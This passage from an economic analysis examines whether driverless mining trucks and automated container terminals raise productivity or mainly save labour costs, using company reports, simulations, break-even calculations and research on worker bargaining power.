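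More truck hours also don't necessarily raise a mine's output. Driverless trucks can run through lunch, but they queue if the shovel operator stops to eat. In the system that Eustace and colleagues modelled, the crusher could take ore or waste rock but not both at once, so the mine could feed it stockpiled waste during shift changes, when no ore trucks were running. Driverless trucks would keep delivering ore during shift changes, so the mine would have to crush the waste at another time.

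Tonnage totals without a manned baseline are even less informative. Roy Hill's 78 converted trucks had moved 300 million tonnes by January 2026, according to Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026). The Construction Index reported a total of 500 million in November, which implies that the trucks averaged roughly 3 million tonnes each per year between the two reports. That is less than Langford's benchmark for manned trucks, but a truck's tonnage depends on its size and how far it has to haul, so the difference isn't evidence that Roy Hill's trucks got worse when they lost their drivers. Epiroc, which supplied the system, published no figures for the same trucks with drivers.

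At least a third of the 15 per cent cost saving that Rio Tinto reported must have come from something other than longer hours. Even if none of a mine's haulage costs rose when its trucks worked longer, 11 per cent more output would cut the cost per tonne by only about 10 per cent (1 − 1/1.11), and in practice fuel and tyre costs do rise with hours. Drivers' wages are the obvious candidate for the rest of the saving, although Atkinson also mentioned lower fuel, tyre and maintenance costs.

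### Two simulations

Simulations can change only the trucks and keep the rest of the mine the same, which no company has done publicly. But modelers have to assume how well a driverless truck performs.

*An interactive simulation model to compare an autonomous haulage truck system*, Parreira's thesis at the University of British Columbia, models part of an unnamed mine where two shovels dug ore and waste. She checked the manned version of the model against four days of real data from February 2010, but the thesis describes no such check for the driverless version.

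In her model, driverless trucks produced 21.3 per cent more than manned trucks, which she attributes to utilisation. They drove more slowly, but their average cycle was shorter because manned trucks had to gather at a parking lot for breaks, for safety reasons, and the model counted those detours as part of the cycle. A company that reports "faster cycle times" may therefore be describing fewer breaks. Driverless trucks also drove more consistently, which cut their time in queues by 28.7 per cent, and they used 6.1 per cent less fuel per tonne and wore their tyres 7.6 per cent less.

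Parreira then compared the cost of seven driverless trucks with that of nine manned ones, fleets she had sized to produce the same amount, and found an after-tax return of 48.7 per cent on the extra investment. At her headline gain of 21.3 per cent per truck, it would take 7.4 driverless trucks to match nine manned ones, so the comparison relies on a somewhat larger gain. It also combines the savings from buying fewer trucks and paying no drivers.

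The second simulation examined how big trucks should be once there are no drivers to pay. In *Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks*, Malykhanov and Vosloo (2024) compared 100-ton trucks with much cheaper 40-ton trucks at an imaginary North American mine. They ran 924 simulations with different numbers of trucks and excavators, at three pit depths and with average hauls of 1.5 to 4.8 kilometres. They calculated the mine's net present value, which is what all its future profits, after investment, are worth today.

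| Trucks | Net present value compared with manned 100-ton trucks |
|---|---|
| Driverless 100-ton | +23% |
| Manned 40-ton | −9% |
| Driverless 40-ton | +31% |

Small trucks are a bad choice when each one needs a driver, but removing the drivers makes them the best choice. Going driverless raised the mine's value by 23 per cent with big trucks and by 44 per cent with small ones (1.31 ÷ 0.91). If this is right, a company that replaces its drivers with software has to change its trucks as well to get the full benefit.

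Malykhanov and Vosloo's result is weaker evidence of higher productivity than it may seem. Net present value combines extra tonnes with saved wages, and they attribute the result to both. Their model also assumed that breaks and uneven human driving slow a fleet down, so some advantage for driverless trucks was built in. The study began when Pronto AI, which sells driverless systems, asked a consultancy to quantify their value. The two simulations also differ on speed, with driverless trucks hauling more slowly in Parreira's model and faster in Malykhanov and Vosloo's. In both, fleets lose time because people take breaks and drive unevenly.

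### What driverless trucks lose

Driverless trucks are known to struggle in rain. When Komatsu unveiled a truck without a cab in 2016, it expected the new design to help at mines where existing driverless trucks had trouble with slippery ground or cramped loading areas, according to Flannery. In 2021, while Newmont was introducing a $150 million driverless system at Boddington, its gold mine in Western Australia, it reported heavy rain, unreliable shovels and delays in maintaining the working surfaces as the pit got deeper. Boddington moved less rock than planned, and Newmont expected the mine's gold output for the year to be about 140,000 ounces below the original forecast, according to Global Mining Review's *Newmont provides update on Boddington Mine*. That was a big shortfall for a mine that had produced 670,000 ounces the year before, but Newmont didn't separate the effect of the new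 trucks from that of the weather and the shovels.

Driverless trucks also depend on a wireless network, whereas a manned truck could keep driving if it lost its signal. At one Western Australian mine, a trailer that provided coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped, as they were designed to. The mine then sent people out to recover them by hand, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines safety significant incident report no 286*.

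Running manned and driverless trucks at the same mine causes a different kind of loss. Whitehaven Coal tested driverless trucks at Maules Creek, a coal mine in New South Wales, and kept the two fleets apart. Separating them caused congestion because there were few places to dump rock, according to Whitehaven Coal's *Quarterly Report (Q4 FY23)* (2023), which also attributed the mine's poor production in early 2023 to labour shortages and bad weather. The company ended the trial a year later, hoping this would "release productivity constraints", according to Mining Monthly's *Whitehaven ending Maules Creek AHS trial*.

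Whitehaven Coal (2024) reported that the mine's output in the nine months to March 2024 was 42 per cent higher than a year earlier. But the mine went back to drivers only in the last three of those months, so most of the recovery happened while the driverless trial was still running.

Whitehaven has since been disappointed again. In 2024 it bought two Queensland coal mines, one of which, Daunia, already had driverless Caterpillar trucks. In Whitehaven Coal's *H1 FY26 Financial Results* (2026), chief executive Paul Flynn told investors that the company had assumed better productivity from the driverless fleet when it bought the mines. "It's not there yet," he said, listing this among several temporary reasons for higher costs. Mining Monthly's *Automation disappoints for Whitehaven* identified the mine as Daunia. Flynn was comparing the trucks with the company's expectations, so they may still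 be more productive than manned trucks would be.

Sensors, wireless networks and well-kept roads also cost money, and none of the companies' headline figures show how much. According to Flannery, Rio Tinto believes its maintenance costs fell overall.

These losses should reduce Rio Tinto's reported gains only slightly. The 700 hours are an average of hours worked over a full year, so they already exclude time lost to rain or network outages. The effect of mixed traffic is less certain, because manned trucks may also lose time keeping clear of the driverless ones. If they do, comparing the two fleets makes the driverless trucks look better than they are.

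Other mines probably do worse on average than Rio Tinto and Fortescue. Both companies had flat, dry sites, large fleets and years to learn. Even so, Rio Tinto needed more than four years to move its first 100 million tonnes without drivers. Companies also have more reason to publicise a success than a failure. Whitehaven's problems became public largely because it had to explain its production and costs to investors.

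*Innovation slump drags mining productivity down* reports that industry-wide mining productivity has fallen by half since 1997, while manufacturing productivity has more than doubled. *Mining productivity stalls despite advances in automation and AI, says McKinsey* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that McKinsey found mining productivity still stagnating in October 2026. These figures are weak evidence against driverless trucks. McKinsey blames the long decline on deeper pits, longer hauls and poorer ore, and automated machines are still too small a share of the world's mining equipment to have offset these effects.

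### Do hours gained from breaks count as productivity?

By the definition used so far, the extra hours count as a productivity edge. The objection is that the truck could always have worked those hours, but stood idle during its driver's meal breaks and at shift changes. A mine could recover some of that time with more people, using relief drivers to cover breaks and having the next shift take over each truck directly instead of parking them all at once. With five drivers per truck, as in the earlier container-yard example, 11 per cent more driving time would take roughly half a driver more per truck, plus the time relief drivers spend getting from one truck to the next. On this view, a driverless truck saves labour, because the mine doesn't have to hire that extra half a driver.

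One test is whether the advantage would last if drivers cost nothing and were always available. A truck that drove better than any person would still be more productive. But most of the 700 hours would disappear, because the mine would put a relief driver in every truck. Some would remain, since swapping drivers takes time and some sites require trucks to park during breaks for safety.

The objection goes too far because relief drivers cost money. A well-run manned mine will already employ them if they cost less than the extra rock is worth, and driverless trucks then save their wages without adding output. If relief drivers cost more than that, the manned mine leaves its trucks idle, and driverless trucks increase output. Rio Tinto had a strong incentive to keep its manned trucks moving, yet it left about 700 hours per truck unused. Employing another driver in the Pilbara also means paying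 for flights and accommodation, so driverless trucks probably turned most of those hours into extra output that the company couldn't have got more cheaply by hiring people.

The size of the productivity advantage in Rio Tinto's figures therefore depends heavily on how many of the hours a manned mine could reasonably have recovered. The table is based on an assumed 11 per cent rise in hours.

| Share of the extra hours that relief drivers could have covered | Productivity edge if the total gain was 12% | Productivity edge if it was 15% |
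|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% |
| Half | about 6% | about 9% |
| All | about 1% | about 4% |

In the top row, the claim is wrong about mines, because driverless trucks clearly produced more. In the bottom row, it is mostly right, because little advantage remains once the labour saving is removed. The Pilbara is probably closer to the top row, for the reason just given. But even there, the claim is right that the extra output exists because drivers are expensive and hard to get. A mine with plenty of cheap drivers could get most of that extra output by hiring more of them.

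Maules Creek comes closest to testing this, although congestion there makes the result hard to interpret. When labour shortages eased, Whitehaven went back to a fully manned fleet. Flynn told investors the decision was "influenced by the fact that we do have labour available to us", according to Mining Review's *Employer cancels driverless truck plan at coal mine*.

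## Labour cost and remoteness

Whitehaven's return to drivers at Maules Creek suggests that the choice between drivers and driverless machines depends partly on the cost and availability of drivers. In high-wage countries, the saving on labour can probably pay for driverless machines even if they produce no more than manned ones. At low wages it probably can't, so labour cost alone doesn't explain the rapid growth of driverless machines in China. A remote site makes each worker more expensive, but a company can also reduce that expense by moving its operators to a city, which weakens remoteness as a reason to stop using operators.

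### When removing an operator pays

A company gains by removing the operator from a machine if

n·w·(1 − s) + v·ΔQ > r·K + m

The left side is the yearly gain from saved labour and the margin on any extra output. The right side is the yearly cost of the extra equipment and its upkeep. The values below are assumptions for one haul truck at a remote Australian mine.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
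|---|---|---|
| n | Operators needed to run one machine around the clock | 4.5 |
| w | Full yearly cost of each operator | A$200,000 |
| s | Share of that labour the company keeps as supervision | 0.3 |
| ΔQ | Change in yearly output | 0 |
| v | Margin on each extra unit of output | not needed while ΔQ is 0 |
| K | Extra capital | A$1.5 million |
| r | Yearly charge on that capital | 15% |
| m | Extra maintenance per year | A$100,000 |

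The mine saves 4.5 × A$200,000 × 0.7 = A$630,000 a year in labour. It pays 0.15 × A$1.5 million + A$100,000 = A$325,000. Removing the driver therefore saves a net A$305,000 a year, even though the truck moves no more rock than before.

Labour savings alone cover the cost of the change when w, the cost per driver, is A$325,000 ÷ (4.5 × 0.7), or about A$103,000. If drivers cost less than that, the mine needs extra output to justify the change. At A$30,000 per driver, it would save only A$94,500 per truck, and each truck would have to earn about A$230,000 a year in extra margin to cover the rest.

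The staffing figures are well supported. Craig Watkins, a commercial manager at Caterpillar, said in *Selling autonomous trucks moves from push to pull* (2018) that a manned truck needs about four and a half people and that driverless ones had just dropped below 0.8. That puts s at about 0.18, including controllers and the people who maintain the wireless network. According to S&P Global, BHP expected to create up to 60 roles when it converted 41 trucks at South Flank, an iron-ore mine in the Pilbara, which is about 1.5 people per truck, or an s of 0.33. Bird (2019) writes in *Autonomous Mining Equipment* that each truck typically loses four operators and gains about one technical or support worker. The assumed 0.3 is towards the cautious end of this range.

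Equipment costs less per truck in a larger fleet. Bird puts the cost at up to US$1 million per truck, plus up to US$20 million to set up the site. At those maximum prices, a mine with 10 trucks pays US$3 million per truck, while a mine with 100 pays US$1.2 million. In *Aussie coal producers dabbling further in automation*, Roker reports that Brent Spalding of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the cost of retrofitting a truck at about US$500,000. The assumed A$1.5 million is reasonable for a large fleet but too low for a small one.

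Extra maintenance could cost more or less than A$100,000. *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks* (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020) lists the additional costs as more work for the graders and dozers that maintain the roads, network upkeep, and software licences. But it also reports that a Pilbara mine can budget for tyres to last 7,500 hours on driverless trucks, compared with 5,000 on manned ones. On a large truck, the tyre saving could offset much of the extra cost.

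### What a driver costs a remote mine

The full cost of a driver affects the result most and is the hardest number to find. It includes pay, flights, a room and meals in a camp, and the cost of replacing people who leave. Few public figures separate these items.

The best substitute is a 2012 estimate by the bank UBS that Rio Tinto could save $72 million a year and cut 600 jobs, or $120,000 for each job cut. The Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining's *Exploring the social dimensions of autonomous and remote operation mining* (2013) reports that the estimate assumed half of the company's trucks would be driverless. Rio Tinto aimed to reach that share by 2015 but was still far below it in 2018.

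It isn't clear whether the $72 million includes wages. Mining Monthly attributed the savings to accommodation and to flying workers in and out. If the $72 million covers only those items, wages are an additional saving, and the assumed A$200,000 per driver may be too low. If the $120,000 is the whole cost of a worker, the financial advantage of driverless trucks was much smaller. The Australian and US dollars were worth about the same in 2012, so the labour saving would have been about A$378,000 per truck, only A$53,000 more than the assumed cost of automation.

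The labour saving, which UBS put at up to 30 US cents per tonne, was small compared with the cost of producing iron ore. The big Pilbara companies' average operating cost was $13.63 per tonne in 2017, according to *Automation to further lower Pilbara costs*, so 30 cents would be about 2 per cent. The same article reported GlobalData's forecast that automation would cut costs by 50 to 62 cents per tonne by 2020, but this included better use of the trucks as well as lower labour costs.

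A shortage of drivers is a separate problem from their cost. Mining Monthly reported that Rio Tinto had raised its planned driverless fleet from 10 trucks to 150 in response to a skills shortage. A mine that can't fill a driver's seat saves the wage but loses the truck's output. If it can't staff one shift in twenty, a driverless truck would produce about 5 per cent more than a manned one without being any faster or taking fewer breaks. A company could truthfully report this as a productivity gain, although it results from a labour shortage.

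Camp life probably contributes to the shortage. Watkins thought fewer people wanted to operate a machine for 12 hours a day or spend time away from home. The research firm Thunder Said Energy makes a similar point about two-week stints in a camp in the Australian heat. Caterpillar sells the automated alternative, so Watkins had a reason to stress this, but Rio Tinto, a buyer, gave much the same explanation.

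A shortage also means that a company can save labour without dismissing anyone. If the company is growing, much of the saving comes from recruiting fewer drivers. BHP didn't expect any job losses at South Flank. The Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining thought in 2013 that automation would slow the growth of Australian mining jobs but was unlikely to reduce their total, because the industry was expanding so fast.

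### Wages or extra output?

Labour cost helped start the move to driverless trucks in Australia. Bellamy and Pravica (2011), in *Assessing the impact of driverless haul trucks in Australian surface mining*, describe automation as a way for mining companies to offset rising labour costs. Miller and Price (2016), in *Autonomous Haul System Savings*, accept that the rising cost of operators may have driven the first purchases, but argue that the improvements reported by the big iron-ore companies far exceed what a smaller workforce could save.

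A worked example by Richard Price, which Bird summarises, has the same implication. In the example, a mine spends A$18.5 million to convert ten 180-tonne trucks and the infrastructure around them. Each year it saves A$2.7 million on labour and A$1.2 million on tyres, and produces A$22.5 million of additional output, which makes up 85 per cent of the benefit. At a capital charge of 15 per cent, the conversion costs about A$2.8 million a year, so the labour saving alone would not quite cover it.

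The labour saving in Price's example is A$270,000 per truck, less than half of the A$630,000 calculated above. His mine is medium-sized and may be less remote than the Pilbara. The A$22.5 million may also overstate the benefit. If it is the sales value of the extra output, it leaves out the cost of digging, crushing and shipping that output. Price and Miller both work for MTGA, a consultancy that has been involved in most of the Pilbara's driverless projects. They know the subject well, but their two papers aren't independent of each other, and MTGA benefits when mines automate.

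Extra output is valuable only if the mine can use it. In Langford's benchmarks, a driverless truck moves about 750,000 tonnes more per year than a manned one. If each of those tonnes adds more than 84 cents to the mine's margin, the extra output is worth more than the assumed A$630,000 labour saving. If the shovels, the crusher or the railway are already at their limit, the extra tonnes are worth nothing, and the mine can benefit only by running fewer trucks, which saves equipment and drivers.

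Wood Mackenzie's estimates suggest that labour savings account for more of the gain from automation in coal mines than in iron-ore mines. Spalding said productivity had risen 15 to 20 per cent at driverless iron-ore mines, mainly because of higher output. For an average Australian surface coal mine, he calculated that a 15 per cent improvement would lower costs by US$2.69 per tonne, with labour accounting for more than 60 per cent of the saving. Without a cut in labour or a rise in output, the mine would save only about US$1 per tonne.

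The coal result follows partly from Spalding's assumption that labour productivity across the mine would rise by the same 15 per cent as truck haulage. He also measured only the cost per tonne, which leaves out the profit on any additional coal. The result still shows how much a mine with no use for extra output would depend on labour savings.

Savings on drivers' wages could also account for much of the 15 per cent cost reduction that Rio Tinto reported. Thunder Said Energy puts labour at 15 to 20 per cent of the cost of operating a mine truck. If automation removes 70 per cent of that labour, it cuts operating costs by about 10 to 14 per cent, before the cost of the new equipment. Labour's share is probably higher in the Pilbara, where workers need flights and accommodation.

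Finch, a source quoted by IHS Markit, said the real cost advantages of automation were constant availability and lower maintenance, rather than replacing workers. According to Finch, trucks were lasting up to 50,000 or 60,000 hours instead of 30,000 or 40,000. Trucks that last half as long again would save a substantial amount even without lower labour costs.

Labour cost was therefore a strong reason to automate in the Pilbara, and may have been enough on its own. Saving labour probably wasn't the largest benefit at iron-ore mines that could sell everything they dug.

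### The same calculation for a container terminal

Knatz and colleagues report that dockworkers can account for as much as 50 per cent of a conventional terminal's operating costs. Automation removes about 50 to 60 per cent of the labour needed per quay crane, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 25 to 30 per cent of operating costs, which is at or just above McKinsey's 25 per cent threshold for a new automated terminal. If labour is only 30 per cent of operating costs, the saving is 15 to 18 per cent, which is below the threshold.

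| Labour's share of operating costs | Saving if automation removes 50% of labour | Saving if it removes 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 30% |
| 38% | 19% | 23% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% |

Even a terminal that removed 60 per cent of its workers would need a labour share of at least 42 per cent to reach the threshold through labour savings alone. Few terminals may remove that many, because the estimate of 50 to 60 per cent applies to the gang that serves a quay crane. It is based on a conventional gang of eight tractor drivers, two crane operators, four people directing traffic under the crane and a signaller. A terminal also employs planners, mechanics and managers, and automation removes far fewer of their jobs.

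Silveira's (2018) thesis, *Container Terminal Automation in Port of Santos*, compares two hypothetical terminals in Brazil's busiest container port, one manned and one automated, each handling 2 million TEU a year. Personnel make up 38 per cent of the manned terminal's operating costs, but crane and vehicle operators account for only a fifth of personnel costs. Automation cuts the number of operators from 422 to 49 and saves R$46 million a year in pay, which is 17 per cent of personnel costs and less than 7 per cent of operating costs.

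Even so, Silveira concludes that automation would pay in Santos, where he puts the yearly cost of a yard-crane operator at about US$41,000 and a vehicle driver at US$35,000. He publishes rates of return of 30 per cent for the automated terminal and 24 per cent for the manned one. These rates aren't reliable, because the automated terminal's cash-flow table repeats the manned terminal's figures for the first five years, including the manned terminal's smaller investment.

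By Silveira's figures, the automated terminal costs R$291 million more to build and equip, or roughly R$44 million a year at an annual capital charge of 15 per cent. The saving in operators' pay just covers that. He also expects the terminal to save R$34 million a year on fuel, maintenance and electricity, which would leave it about R$37 million a year ahead.

That result depends on favourable assumptions. Silveira budgets for no staff to supervise the unmanned vehicles, and he expects maintenance costs to fall by a fifth, although automated terminals elsewhere have needed more mechanics. He puts the total cost of his automated terminal at about US$250 million, while TraPac spent $700 million on partial automation in Los Angeles. A 7 per cent fall in traffic would also wipe out the gain, because his accounts for the manned terminal imply a margin of about R$275 per TEU, and the lost traffic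 would therefore cost R$38 million a year. A slower terminal would lose that much only if it had enough customers to fill its capacity.

Comparing ports with mines still shows why automation doesn't become profitable at the same wage everywhere. Silveira's terminal spends about US$240,000 of extra capital per operator job removed. The assumed driverless truck requires A$1.5 million to remove 3.15 jobs, or about A$480,000 per job. If port equipment really is that much cheaper per job removed, a port can profit from automation at wages too low to justify it at a mine.

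### Moving operators to a city instead

A company with a remote site can respond to the cost of flights and camps by having its operators control the machines from a city, or by no longer using operators. The Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining's *Autonomous and Remote Operation Technologies in Australian Mining* (2011) treats these as different levels of automation, with autonomous systems needing the least human involvement.

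Remote control and autonomy both solve the problem of distance. Bird points out that remote control lets staff live at home with their families, gives the company more people to recruit from, and reduces the need for camps. The company can get all of these benefits without self-driving machines.

The break-even condition can separate the two effects. If c is the yearly cost of the same worker in a city, moving the operators there saves n·(w − c), which is the saving due to distance. Removing their jobs after that saves a further n·c·(1 − s), which depends on the ordinary city wage.

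Suppose that a driver costs A$200,000 at the mine and would cost A$130,000 in Perth. Moving the work saves 4.5 × A$70,000 = A$315,000 per truck. Removing the jobs then saves another 4.5 × A$130,000 × 0.7 = A$409,500. That exceeds the full A$325,000 yearly cost of automation, so the company should automate fully. If the city worker cost only A$60,000, moving the work would save A$630,000, but removing the jobs would save only another A$189,000. The company should then keep remote drivers in the city, unless full automation cost less than A$189,000 a year on top of remote control.

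Mining companies have used both remote control and automation. One person at a remote console can run four of Rio Tinto's drill rigs, according to Bird, and Roy Hill has used a remotely controlled dozer. For haul trucks, the big Pilbara companies chose to remove the driver altogether. One likely reason is that a remote driver still needs breaks and shift changes, so remote driving would add few operating hours. Another is that remote driving already requires a reliable network, cameras and electronic controls. Once a mine has paid for those, the remaining cost of removing the driver may be fairly small. Remoteness can therefore lead to automation indirectly, by giving a company a reason to buy much of the equipment that automation needs.

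Container terminals test this argument, because most are close to cities where workers already live. Terminals in Rotterdam and Los Angeles had no flights or camps to save on, yet they removed operators from their yards. Rotterdam also moved some quay-crane operators to desks. Remoteness therefore isn't necessary for either change.

Distance can even be a reason to keep people on site. The Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining found in 2013 that more than half of Aboriginal mine workers in Australia had manual or semi-skilled jobs such as truck driving. Agreements with traditional landowners also increasingly required companies to employ local people. Moving the work to Perth would take those jobs away, and so would automating it. AMC Consultants' *The impact of adapting Automated Haulage Systems* argues that in developing countries where local jobs are a condition of being allowed to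 mine, the labour saving is minimal, but a company may still want driverless trucks because head office can control them more closely.

### Low-wage adopters and high-wage holdouts

If labour cost decides who automates, high-wage countries should lead, and until a few years ago they did. Mining Technology reported 1,068 driverless haul trucks worldwide in May 2022, 83 per cent of them in Australia and Canada. Its later figures show that this pattern had changed by July 2025.

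| Country | May 2022 | July 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 706 | 1,024 | 1.5 times |
| Canada | 177 | 344 | 1.9 times |
| Chile | 33 | 208 | 6 times |
| China | 69 | 2,090 | 30 times |

Part of China's increase may come from "autonomous-ready" trucks that still have drivers, but these are unlikely to account for a thirtyfold rise. The number of autonomous trucks grew fastest in the two countries with lower wages.

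The early lead of Australia and Canada is also limited evidence, because both have high wages and remote mines, so their example can't separate the effects of the two. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) reports a wider count, in which Australia had 44 per cent of the world's autonomous and semi-autonomous fleets of mining equipment and Canada had 16 per cent. But most of the Canadian installations were underground, where companies first adopted automation largely for safety and access, according to Bellamy and Pravica. Komatsu's first commercial driverless fleet started work outside both countries, at Chile's Gabriela Mistral copper mine in 2008, although Chile then took 14 years to reach 33 trucks.

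Cheaper equipment could explain why autonomous trucks have spread in China despite its lower labour costs. At A$30,000 per driver, removing drivers saves money without extra output if the equipment and its maintenance cost less than A$94,500 a year. A mine could stay within that limit with A$40,000 of extra maintenance a year and about A$360,000 of capital, roughly a quarter of the capital assumed for Australia. Two Chinese manufacturers, Tonly and LGMG, now lead Komatsu and Caterpillar in the number of autonomous trucks, according to GlobalData. CiDi, a Chinese supplier, had shipped more than 1,900 by August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Production on that scale usually lowers prices, but neither count shows what the buyers paid.

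Chinese companies may also have had reasons to automate besides saving on wages. Knatz and colleagues note that Chinese container terminals have high staff turnover, so automation saves them from training dockworkers who soon leave. Safety and state backing could matter too. We can't tell how much each factor contributed without Chinese data on costs and output, but low wages clearly didn't prevent adoption.

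High-wage companies that haven't automated are just as informative. Robarts puts the driverless share of Australia's haul trucks at well over 10 per cent, so a large majority may still have drivers. Yet under the assumed values, a driverless truck in Australia would repay its A$1.5 million in less than three years.

Fleet size explains why some mines still use drivers. A truck that saves A$530,000 a year after maintenance can cover about A$3.5 million of capital at a 15 per cent annual charge. At Bird's highest equipment prices, and with A$1.40 to the US dollar, a mine would need at least 14 trucks to bring its cost per truck below that amount. Price gave a lower minimum of six to eight trucks, with more than 12 million tonnes of rock moved per year. Many small mines won't meet even that minimum, however much they pay their drivers.

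Some larger mines have also kept their drivers. In 2019, Bird attributed the slow spread of automation to a shortage of people who understood the technology, limited supply from manufacturers, scarce capital and the industry's conservatism. A simpler explanation is that automation saved less than the assumed values imply. Spalding estimated in 2018 that it made no real difference to the net present value of an iron-ore mine, because the high capital cost cancelled out the lower operating costs. If he was right, even companies with some of the world's most expensive drivers had little to lose by waiting for the equipment to get cheaper.

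## Bargaining power as a motive and as a barrier

At container ports, workers' bargaining power probably gave companies a reason to remove operators, but it also let unions delay automation and claim part of the savings. Bargaining power explains much less about mines. Driverless trucks first spread in the Pilbara, where unions had already lost most of their strength and drivers were paid well mainly because they were scarce and the work was remote.

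### Why a company may automate a job without producing more

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) defines rent as pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere, excluding pay that compensates for danger or hardship and pay that rewards specialised skill. Rent can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or employers who pay extra to keep people working hard.

Suppose a crane operator earns $135,000 a year at a terminal and could earn $100,000 in another job, producing output worth the same amount. The $35,000 difference in pay is the rent. A machine that does the same work at the same speed costs $120,000 a year, which is $15,000 less than the operator's wage, so the company saves money by buying it. But society spends $120,000 on a machine to free a worker who then produces only $100,000 elsewhere, so it loses $20,000 a year.

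| Yearly cost of the machine | Company's gain | Operator's loss | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $45,000 | $35,000 | +$10,000 |
| $120,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 | −$20,000 |
| $135,000 | nothing | $35,000 | −$35,000 |

If a worker could earn w a year elsewhere but is paid μ·w, a company gains by replacing them with a machine that costs c a year whenever c < μ·w. Society gains only if c < w, so a machine that costs between w and μ·w is profitable but wasteful. (In the full model, some displaced workers find other jobs that also pay a rent, which raises the lower end of this range.) Among jobs that are equally easy to automate, companies will therefore tend to start with those that pay the highest rents.

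Acemoglu and Restrepo also use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that cut a company's costs a little without raising productivity much. The World Economic Forum (2020) gives the example of supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's work and the task gets no more efficient. An automated terminal with slower cranes and barely lower unit costs would fit the description too.

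To estimate how much rents matter, Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the wages of 500 demographic groups in the United States from 1980 to 2016. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell furthest behind between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where high-rent jobs should be. The jobs people lost to automation paid, on average, about 35 per cent more than they could earn elsewhere. Automation's cost savings would have raised productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 3 per cent over the whole period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

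The 60 to 90 per cent range is less certain than it looks because it is based on assumed rents of 20 and 35 per cent, and the standard error on the 35 per cent figure implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 59 per cent. If rents were 50 per cent, automation would have lowered productivity by almost half a per cent, whereas most of the gain would probably remain if they were 12 per cent. The range also depends on the assumption that automating a task cuts its cost by 30 per cent.

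Boston Review's *Technology Is Unlikely to Create Shared Prosperity* questions whether automation caused the decline in shared prosperity at all. According to MIT Sloan, Autor and Thompson found that automation can raise the pay of the workers who remain. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell by a third between 1980 and 2018, but their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40 per cent because the remaining work required more expertise.

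The waste also depends on the two sides failing to reach a better deal. In the $120,000 case, an operator who accepted a pay cut to $110,000 would still earn more than in any other job, and the company would save $25,000 instead of $15,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that their result doesn't hold if employers and workers bargain efficiently over jobs as well as pay.

A union that can veto machines could also sell its consent. In the $90,000 case, the company could pay the displaced operator $35,000 a year and still save $10,000. In the $120,000 case it couldn't, because the machine saves only $15,000. So in this example, a union willing to sell its consent would allow the useful machine and block the wasteful one.

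### High pay, strikes and vetoes

Dockworkers often combine high pay with the power to stop work and the power to veto technology, but each of these affects automation differently.

Raising the minimum wage gives workers no more power to strike, but the higher pay can still lead companies to automate. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders from 1992 to 2021. It found that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8 per cent relative to the average.

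The power to stop work depends more on a worker's position than on pay or numbers. About 250 watchmen, around 2 per cent of the workforce, control the gates at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reported that when their contract was about to run out in November 2026, the employers' association said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo. Reuters' *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reported that the two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November.

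Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, explains how this power turns into pay. A company buys its equipment first and negotiates wages afterwards. If it can't recover the money when work stops, workers can demand more. In his model, the wage is

wage = β × [revenue − capital cost × (1 − σ)]

where β is the workers' bargaining strength and σ is the share of the capital cost that the company loses if nobody works. With revenue of 100, a capital cost of 60 and β of 0.5, the wage is 20 if the company can recover all its capital and 50 if it can recover none. A quay wall has no other use, so terminals are close to the second case. Robots that fully replace workers give the company a way out.

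Presidente tested this on data from 53 countries between 1993 and 2013. Countries with stronger unions and labour protections adopted more industrial robots, and the relationship was stronger in industries with high sunk costs (money a company can't get back). He warns that the results don't necessarily show cause and effect. Anelli studied 15 western European countries and found that robots reduced union membership by moving jobs out of traditionally unionised industries, so a weak union may be a result of automation.

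High pay and frequent strikes make a machine more attractive to the company, but a veto over technology can prevent the company from using it.

### A machine that costs as much as its operator

If a company would still want a machine that costs exactly as much as the operator and works no faster, it must have a reason other than today's wages or output.

The container yard in the earlier example spends $4 million a year on 50 operators. Suppose driverless vehicles would also cost $4 million a year, including supervision and maintenance, and move the same 500,000 containers.

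Avoiding strikes would save the yard little money. A ten-day strike once in every six-year contract would stop about 13,700 containers, or 2,300 a year on average. If the yard loses $20 on each one, that's $46,000 a year, just over 1 per cent of the operators' wage bill. The loss could be several times higher if shipping lines moved to another port for good, or lower if most of the cargo just arrived late.

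Future pay rises matter much more. If the operators won a 62 per cent rise over six years, as dockworkers on the American east coast did in 2024, they would cost $2.5 million a year more by the end of the contract. Some of that increase would only match wage growth elsewhere. But much of the machine's cost is fixed when the company buys it, so a company that expected operators to keep winning such rises would have good reason to prefer the machine.

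There are also reasons to prefer human operators. If traffic falls by a fifth, a terminal that hires by the shift can save up to $800,000 in wages, while an automated terminal's machines cost nearly as much as before. If a terminal depends on one supplier for software and spare parts, that supplier may also raise its prices.

Automation can make strikes more expensive if the remaining workers can still stop the terminal. Long Beach Container Terminal cost $1.4 billion. At the 15 per cent capital charge used earlier, that is $210 million a year, or about $575,000 for each day it stands idle. In Presidente's model, the remaining workers could use that to demand higher pay. A company should therefore most want a machine that costs the same as the workers it replaces when it replaces everyone who could stop the work. But automated terminals still need people to lash containers, repair machines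 and guard gates.

### Patrick and the Australian waterfront

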